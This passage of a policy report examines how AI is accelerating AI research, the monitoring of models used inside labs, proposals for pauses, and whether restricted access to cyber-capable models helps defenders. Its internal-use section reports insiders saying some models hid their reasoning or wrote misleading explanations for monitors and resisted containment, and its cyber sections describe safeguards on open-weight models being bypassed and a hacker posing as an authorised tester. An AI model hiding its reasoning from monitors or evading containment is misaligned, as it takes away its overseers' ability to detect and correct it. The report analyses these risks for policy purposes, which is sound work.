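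### Thresholds for AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all written thresholds for this ability. The table gives Google's from the February 2025 version of its framework.

| Threshold | What a model has to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automate AI research, either as a superhuman research scientist or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
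| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Plausibly account for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much |
| Google, faster research | Substantially accelerate AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 |
| Google, full automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

At the High level, OpenAI requires stronger security and does not release the model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. Safeguards at that stage matter more for AI research than for most dangers because the model can have its full effect without leaving the company. Google's 2025 framework recommended stronger protection against theft at both of its levels, and the strongest for full automation. Anthropic relies mainly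 on its Risk Reports, which include a section on automated research.

OpenAI's thresholds leave a lot to its own judgement. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the framework doesn't define what makes a research scientist "superhuman", although models already exceed people at some narrow research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This sounds close to the assistant described in the High threshold. The Critical threshold is further off, because people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

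Anthropic is much nearer to its threshold, and may have passed it. In its public report in August, the company acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the report's private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR, which read the private version, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public. Anthropic later stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

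Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on its study of Anthropic, thinks that Anthropic has already met the condition in its policy. She bases this on the policy and METR's public findings (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Her conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because the policy refers to overall progress, while METR's main estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

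### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up a developer's research. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time researchers, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

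The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also considered evidence outside the index and concluded that the rate had probably about doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. This could mean Anthropic's figures understated its earlier progress, or that Anthropic adjusts its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. A doubling is therefore plausible, but a much smaller acceleration would also fit the public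 data.

The result is also narrower than some press reports suggested. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, and it is uncertain how well that progress carries over to messier work. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes it harder to measure differences between the newest models.

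Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed this evidence to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

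### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the first increase in late 2025.

The blogger nostalgebraist proposes one such factor in a comment on the METR study in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The comment notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to explain it. The likely cause then was large-scale reinforcement learning that taught models to reason. Anthropic's progress did not jump at that time, so its jump in late 2025 may be the same improvement arriving later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had also found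 acceleration in three of four measures of ability and linked it to reasoning models.

This explanation fits the public data well. METR disagrees partly because of evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't tell which view is right. The answer matters for forecasts because a new training method may raise the rate of progress once, whereas AI that speeds up research could produce better research models, which would speed up research further. Cotra's warning that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year depends on this compounding.

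Cotra also estimates how much faster individual researchers must be working. AI progress comes from better methods and more training compute. Suppose each accounted for half of earlier progress. If the overall pace of progress doubles while training compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast. If methods accounted for two thirds of earlier progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

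Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important and uses a simple formula in which the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. If compute stays the same, tripling the rate of discovery requires nine times as much labour, and doubling it requires four times as much. Since easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, Cotra raises her final estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The agreement only weakly supports her estimate, because the formula is a guess and people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

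Code output can be even more misleading. Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR (2026) showed in July that different changes in researchers' work could produce this increase. In one case, AI speeds up coding at least 23-fold, but researchers are only 2.75 times as productive because coding is just part of their work. In another, they produce 4.2 times as much code per hour and spend nearly twice as many hours coding. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic considered that estimate somewhat high too.

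### Results from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published more about individual research tasks. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examined how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run and how often agents succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

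| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. This can limit how much agents speed up research as a whole, because people have to step in wherever agents fail. OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of research activity.

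In its October assessment of Gemini 4 Argon, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. That finding would put Argon below the faster-research level in Google's 2025 framework.

These results are compatible with METR's. OpenAI's agents could complete twice as many tasks while its models improved only slightly faster, if reviewing the work or waiting for computing power took up the time saved. Google may also use AI less effectively in its research than Anthropic does, or the two may disagree about how large an effect must be to count as significant.

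Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on which models the researchers count. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Adding Anthropic's internal models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely. An assessment that covered only released models might miss such an acceleration.

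*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the figures from OpenAI and Google to argue against the fastest forecasts. Many of these forecasts depend on a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a person. Naam calculates that at 80% reliability, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do in ordinary research, but weaker evidence against acceleration, because agents that often fail at long tasks can still save researchers a lot of time on short ones. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

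### Why customer restrictions do little

A developer can deny criminals a model by refusing them accounts, but it keeps full use of any model it withholds from customers. Mowshowitz quotes a rough estimate by Peter Wildeford that AI companies can use about 10,000 times as much computing power with their models as outsiders can.

When Anthropic restricted requests to Fable 5 about developing advanced AI, for example, its own researchers could continue that work with internal models. These limits may stop rivals from copying some of Anthropic's advances, but they can also hinder outside safety researchers, who need capable models to study the same risks.

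### Checks on internal use

A developer can require a model to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, before staff may use it. OpenAI did this with Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, combines such tests with close monitoring whenever the company uses a model internally. The test works as a safeguard only if it blocks access until the model passes, because a result is much harder to act on once a research team depends on the model.

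Even a blocking test can miss problems that appear only in long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model that a limited group of staff used for long-running work, where it failed in ways that earlier tests had not detected. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access. This is a good argument for starting with few users, because the limited period exposed the failures while OpenAI could still withdraw the model easily. A short trial could still miss rare failures.

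Monitoring a model while staff use it takes computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitors needed about 20% as much as the activity they monitored. A company in a hurry could save money by monitoring less, which is a reason to make monitoring coverage a fixed requirement.

Developers also have to protect the model's weights, because a rival or government that stole them could run its own automated research without the developer's safeguards. If the model is good at AI research, the thief could also use it to improve the model further. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra partly for this reason. But encryption cannot prevent authorised staff from using the model too quickly or for unsafe projects.

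Outside reviewers can test a developer's argument that internal use is safe. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research. METR found the evidence inadequate because the report relied on a small survey of staff and treated a missing answer as a negative one. The report also overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion only because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model could not do research unaided in key areas.

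The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was less reassuring about the threshold. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published the review in November, almost four months after the date it assessed. If progress were twice as fast as before, models would improve as much in that time as they previously did in nearly eight months. To influence internal use, a reviewer needs access before staff start using the model.

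According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, OpenAI had no outside evaluator for AI self-improvement in the GPT-5.5 system card, although outsiders tested the model for biological and cyber risks. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research have since spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found several. They tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected the live system, but METR had not verified this.

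### Keeping the strongest models internal

By late November, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could ever safely release their newest models. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates for *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November). They described models far more powerful than any the companies had released. Anthropic had used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to these sources, researchers had found it difficult or impossible to contain the most advanced models in internal tests, and some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the monitors.

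One proposal is to stop releasing the most capable models and use them only inside the company. This would keep a dangerous model away from criminals. The public could still benefit from the abilities the company chose to share, through products such as scientific results or services for businesses. Other insiders want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees told Axios they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

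An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began during training and covered its own use of its models, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic's answer is right about AI research, where internal use is the main source of acceleration. The Hugging Face incident also showed that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. Withholding a model is a reasonable way to prevent misuse, especially if the safeguards for public use are unfinished. But if companies withheld models permanently, outsiders would know less about the most capable ones, and a few companies would have better research tools than everyone else. An internal-only policy would therefore need at least as much outside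 review as a public release, and perhaps more.

### A pause that rivals could verify

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued for having the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI, to help safety research and public institutions keep up. Anthropic expected to join a pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It considered a pause by one company much less useful, because that would mostly change which company was ahead.

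Such an agreement would have to include well-resourced laboratories in several countries. They would need to decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic compares this with arms control, where countries have built ways to check one another's weapons, but admits that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Large data centres also have many ordinary uses, so finding one does not show whether it is training a forbidden model. Arms control treaties took decades to prepare, and Anthropic does not think the world has that long.

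The objection to waiting for rivals also applies to this plan, because each company can continue until all the others agree. Mowshowitz points out that the laboratories could choose to stop. Anthropic expects that it "would" pause, but this is weaker than a binding promise and depends on a verification system that does not exist.

METR's study shows how difficult verification would be. It required eleven weeks of access to Anthropic, which had agreed to cooperate but still kept most of the best evidence secret to protect its lead. Inspectors under an international agreement would need similar information from companies that distrust one another, some of which might be hiding their work. The inspectors would also need a way to report a violation without revealing the methods they had seen.

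OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits would not necessarily require everyone to stop at once. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass.

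OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to help decide when a model has reached a threshold. A common measure would make it harder for each company to choose the benchmark that suits it. However, perplexity alone could miss dangerous changes, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at pursuing goals without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI had trained the main attacking model in the Hugging Face incident to persist with hard tasks, and a threshold based only on perplexity might have missed it.

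## Whether restricted access helps defenders more than attackers

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict some models to give defenders time, because both companies expect attackers to get equally good models later. Approved defenders get the model first and use it to find flaws. People confirm the flaws and report them, maintainers write patches, and users install the patches. When attackers later get an equally good model, many of the flaws it could have found are gone. If any step takes too long, attackers can exploit flaws that defenders already know about.

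### What approved defenders found

Anthropic reported that Project Glasswing's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software in the first month. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Outsiders can't check most of these totals yet, because the partners withhold details until users have had time to update.

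Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reports in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview. Work with the older Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* counts 423 Firefox security fixes in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement both to much more capable models and to Mozilla becoming much better at directing them and filtering their output. Since both changes happened within a few months, the jump from 22 to 271 probably overstates what Mythos Preview added.

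By August, OpenAI had also used its security model GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in a popular operating-system kernel, three critical ones in a database and at least five in a mobile operating system. In November it announced the results for GPT-6 Cyber. Shao reports that researchers found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, in addition to the 948 Linux kernel exploits.

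A working exploit is better evidence of a real flaw than a scan result, but all these figures count discoveries, which protect nobody until someone repairs the flaws. The Firefox results also suggest that one round of scanning misses many flaws. Mozilla had fixed hundreds in April, and a newer model still found 81 serious ones. Some may be in code written since then, but others were probably already there in April.

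### From discovery to patch

The best public record of what happens after flaws are discovered covers Anthropic's scans of open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the totals for 22 May to a security mailing list. Garrity (2026), writing for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger almost five months into Glasswing. The table covers flaws of every severity, but the 90.6% figure covers only those the model had rated high or critical.

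| Stage | 22 May 2026 | Almost five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Share of checked findings that were real | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,545 |
| Known patches | 97 | 202 or 421 |
| Patches installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

The two later figures for patches come from Anthropic's ledger, which listed 202 fixed findings, and its dashboard, which showed 421. Garrity found other totals that didn't match, and suspects that AI helped compile the ledger and that people reviewed it too little.

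Maintainers had 2,096 reports that Anthropic had not confirmed as fixed. At 202 patches in five months, they would need more than four years to get through them, and at 421 they would need about two. These estimates are rough, because maintainers may have fixed some flaws without announcing it, and some reports will turn out to be wrong. But they also leave out more than 23,000 findings that had not reached the ledger.

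People are the bottleneck at several points. In May, Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported. It was reproducing each flaw and writing a careful report, partly because maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports. Anthropic sent 1,129 unvetted findings to some maintainers who preferred to skip this check.

According to Anthropic, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably leaves out the slowest repairs, because it was calculated when maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them.

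Garrity also doubts that 91.4% of the checked findings were real. Of the 449 reports with an outcome, 247 were withdrawn or duplicates and 202 led to fixes. However, withdrawing a report usually takes less time than writing a patch, so early outcomes may make the findings look worse than they are. The severity figures are harder to dismiss. Where the ledger gave both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, but maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. A maintainer who trusts the model's ratings may therefore spend scarce time on the wrong repairs.

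Delays also waste some of the work. Maintainers had patched 18 of the listed flaws before Anthropic reported them. If others can find the same flaws independently, attackers may be able to as well.

Companies that scan their own code can patch it much faster. In three weeks, business customers of Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, included more than five times as many patches as usual in one release. A head start is most useful to organisations like these, which can write and ship their own patches. Volunteer maintainers who already have a backlog of reports may gain little from receiving more.

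### Patches that users have not installed

Publishing a patch endangers users who haven't installed it, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect these users, but the changed code alone can be enough to identify the flaw.

Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could build exploits from software patches. Given 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built 8 working exploits on its own. Given 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public, it built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary account full control. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits when the company turned off their safeguards.

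An attacker doesn't need a restricted model to exploit a security flaw before users receive the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's code before it ships them to users, and the researchers gave the model only what was public when each version came out. GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user could lose private files just by loading the attacker's page.

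Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's protections. Mozilla patched that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Chrome cost about the same in total but failed, so a well-defended browser can still withstand attacks by this model.

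The experiment complicates the case for giving defenders a head start, because each fix they make can give attackers with weaker models a clue to the flaw. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and releasing them sooner after they are written. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but that may be too slow when an attack takes less than two days to build.

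Servers often depend on an administrator to install updates. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in September, attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, one day after its disclosure. US government agencies had three days to patch it, according to *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Neither report shows that the attackers used AI, but their speed matters whether or not they did.

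An update can also miss part of the problem. After someone tried to break into the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, a version of the Linux operating system, its maintainers found that upgrading GitLab had not fixed a flaw in Ruby, the programming language GitLab runs on (The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026)). Sometimes the public learns of a flaw before a fix is available. Details of two critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, leaked while developers were still preparing emergency fixes (The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026)).

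### How long the head start lasts

Defenders with access to a restricted model lose their head start over criminals when criminals can get an equally good model without effective safeguards. Open-weight models are the most likely source, since users can retrain them to stop refusing requests.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the lag for the later GLM-5.3 using an index of cyber tests from Epoch AI. The newest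 estimate, in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and suggests that the gap has stayed about the same.

| Estimate by | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, tests of single skills | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
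| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models at the time | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 5 months, until Moonshot published the weights |

The range is fairly narrow given how much the tests differ. AISI treats its results from simulated networks as weaker evidence, because it has few of them and can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or persistence. Open-weight models seem to lag further in cybersecurity than in general ability, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave an average lag of four months in May.

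It is less clear when attackers gained access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Writing for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models "have now arrived", since GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits on its own. But a lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but less reliably. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stress the danger of a rival's free model, though CAISI's and AISI's results for similar models make its concern credible.

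Many defenders had a shorter head start than these figures suggest. Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview for more than four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, but the roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June had it for less than three. When it announced their addition, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

A six-month head start is long enough to repair a typical flaw if someone starts at once. Whether the patch takes two weeks or the full 90 days that researchers usually allow, users still have time to update. But six months is too short to work through thousands of reports at the rate in Anthropic's ledger. The head start therefore helps only with the flaws that defenders choose to repair first, which makes errors in Claude's severity ratings more harmful.

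### What attackers have done so far

General releases already helped attackers, who didn't have to wait for open-weight models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a case that the security group OALABS reconstructed from files on a server the attacker had used. One hacker with limited skills used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker often gave vague instructions, and the model worked out which services were exposed, wrote exploit code and collected data.

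The hacker claimed to be doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Developers have strengthened their safeguards since these older models, so newer ones might have stopped more of this work. But the case shows that an attacker can do a lot of damage without the best model. Uren thinks the same hacker could now do the same work with an open-weight model small enough to run at home.

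Open-weight models do little to prevent misuse. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude with its safeguards in place. Ament and colleagues presented their Firefox work as a security exercise and met no refusals. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

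There is much less evidence that criminals have used these models to cause new kinds of harm. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. A series of serious security failures, which people called Black October, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still mostly defends his view, but he admits he is nervous about it and no longer thinks "fine" is the right word.

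Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026) lists some of the security news from 21 and 22 October. GitLab disclosed a maximum-severity flaw that had been in its software since 2014, someone published a version of the AI tool LiteLLM that stole passwords, and the hosting company Zeabur announced that it would close after intruders compromised 321,810 accounts. The list mixes newly found flaws with break-ins. A burst of disclosures may mean that defenders are finding old mistakes, so it is weak evidence that attackers are winning.

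Le Fil IA also reports a case with a clearer link to AI, in which Microsoft blamed a China-aligned group, Storm-0940, for compromising the software company ConnectWise. The group used ARTEX, an open framework for AI agents that test security, against Microsoft 365 accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. It made about 2,900 login attempts a minute and sometimes had privileged access within three hours. The article is a machine-written summary that no person read before publication, so its details need checking. If they are right, part of the campaign depended on trying logins very quickly, and restricting models that write exploits would have done little to stop that part.

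### Saxe's case for wide access

The security writer Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that developers should give everyone their best cyber models and watch for abuse. Saxe reasons that both sides can use a new ability, so the outcome depends on which side adopts it faster. In Saxe's view, defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. A skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation with older methods, so it gains less from a better model.

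Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, adds that attackers have good reason to avoid closed models. The developer keeps records that reveal an attacker's targets and methods if it later discovers the attack, whereas an attacker with an open-weight model can work unobserved. Saxe argues that withholding closed models hinders defenders a lot and attackers little, because serious attackers will choose open ones.

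Saxe wants developers to offer general access, monitor use, and respond quickly to abuse. Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, and accepts that this would help some attackers, but thinks it is more dangerous for Western companies to run much of their infrastructure on models that China's government might influence. Saxe thinks most defenders would gain more by fixing ordinary weaknesses, such as missing two-factor authentication and outdated software, than by worrying about exotic exploits.

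Reports from developers and governments about attackers gave this claim some support when Saxe made it in July. Saxe read threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as showing that AI mostly improved existing methods, especially reconnaissance and tricking people. The 2,100 patches by business customers in three weeks also show that defenders can achieve a lot with a generally available model.

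Monitoring is the weakest part of the case. The hacker in Uren's account used closed models even though their use was recorded, continued after being flagged ten times, and was discovered because OALABS obtained files from a compromised server. Monitoring may deter a careful intelligence agency much more than a careless criminal. It also works best after an attack, which does little to help the companies whose data the hacker took.

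Wide access wouldn't remove the shortage of people to check and repair flaws either. If thousands more researchers scanned the same open-source projects, maintainers would get more reports, many of them duplicates. Saxe's argument is stronger for organisations that scan and repair their own systems, and for investigators who need help during an attack.

### Software that is slow to patch

The best reply to Saxe is that a head start matters most for widely used software that takes a long time to repair. In a simple case, attackers could find and exploit a flaw as soon as they had a model equal to the defenders'. If both sides got the model on the same day, users would be exposed until they installed the patch. If defenders got it six months earlier, users of a program that takes one month to repair and update would avoid one month of exposure. For a program that takes a year, users would avoid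 six months of exposure but still be exposed for the other six.

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a software library that billions of devices use to secure their connections. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library now has a patch, but many device makers have to build it into their own products before their customers are safe. They need a much longer head start on attackers than a company that runs a website, which can usually update its site the same day.

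The calculation leaves out what attackers can learn from published patches. Once wolfSSL's fix is public, attackers may be able to work backwards from it to the flaw, using models they already have. For software that is updated slowly, a head start works best if suppliers can prepare their updates together and keep the details private until most are ready. That is easier with 200 known organisations than with everyone, but details can still leak, as they did with PHP2Shell.

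This reply justifies giving suppliers of important software early access, but not keeping everyone else waiting for years. It also has little bearing on tasks such as investigating a break-in, where the user isn't looking for new flaws in other people's software. Since Anthropic and OpenAI already offer strong models to everyone, their disagreement with Saxe is partly about how much the safeguards on those models should block.

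Open-weight models can help defenders too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai offers to scan open-source maintainers' code with a GLM model. The company also acknowledges that it can't control how people use the model once the weights are published. Ament and colleagues don't say whether such models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

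### Evidence that could settle the dispute

If restricted access works, then once open-weight models catch up, software that defenders scanned early should suffer fewer successful attacks than similar software they didn't scan. Nobody can make that comparison properly yet. Anthropic chose partners whose software was especially important, and attackers prefer such software for the same reason. Anthropic also scanned many open-source projects that might otherwise have served as a comparison group.

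It is hard to tell from the number of attacks whether restricted access helped defenders more than attackers, because too much else changed at the same time. Between April and November, ordinary customers got access to Fable and Astra, Z.ai and Moonshot published much stronger open-weight models, and defenders learned to use AI better. Any of these changes could have caused a rise or fall in attacks. The counts are also incomplete, because victims often keep break-ins secret and attacks prevented by a patch leave no record.

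Researchers could get some evidence sooner by running an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 on versions of programs from before Glasswing began. If it found many of the flaws that Glasswing members had since repaired, the head start probably kept attackers from using them. If it found almost none, the repairs either made little difference to attackers with that model or removed flaws that only a better model could exploit. The test would have to use flaws whose details were still private, since details of the others might have been in the model's training data.

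Developers could test Saxe's argument by publishing how many criminal operations they detect on their general models, how long each had been running before it was detected, and how often the first warning came from someone else. A high detection rate would strengthen the case for wide access, especially if developers stopped most operations before the attacker got into the target's systems. But a developer can't count the operations it never detected, so outsiders would need to run authorised simulated attacks to estimate how many it misses.

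The most convincing evidence would come from admitting some applicants at random. Anthropic already has more applicants for Red Team Access than it can review on time, so it could draw lots among equally suitable organisations to decide who gets a model first. It could then compare how quickly the two groups fix serious flaws and how often attackers break into their systems. Successful break-ins may be too rare to show a difference in a small group, and open-weight models would probably catch up within months. The comparison would therefore have to rely mainly on repair times, which are easier to measure but are only indirect evidence of whether anyone is safer.

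## What governments require and request

Governments set rules for the developers of restricted models, test the models before release, and use them. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers to manage and report risks, but let companies decide who may use a restricted model. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to decide who could use two of Anthropic's models.

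### State laws and the EU's AI Act

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover developers of the most powerful models and put the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York and California require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The two states differ most in how soon developers must report an incident, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

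| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Published framework | Required | Required | Required, with yearly updates |
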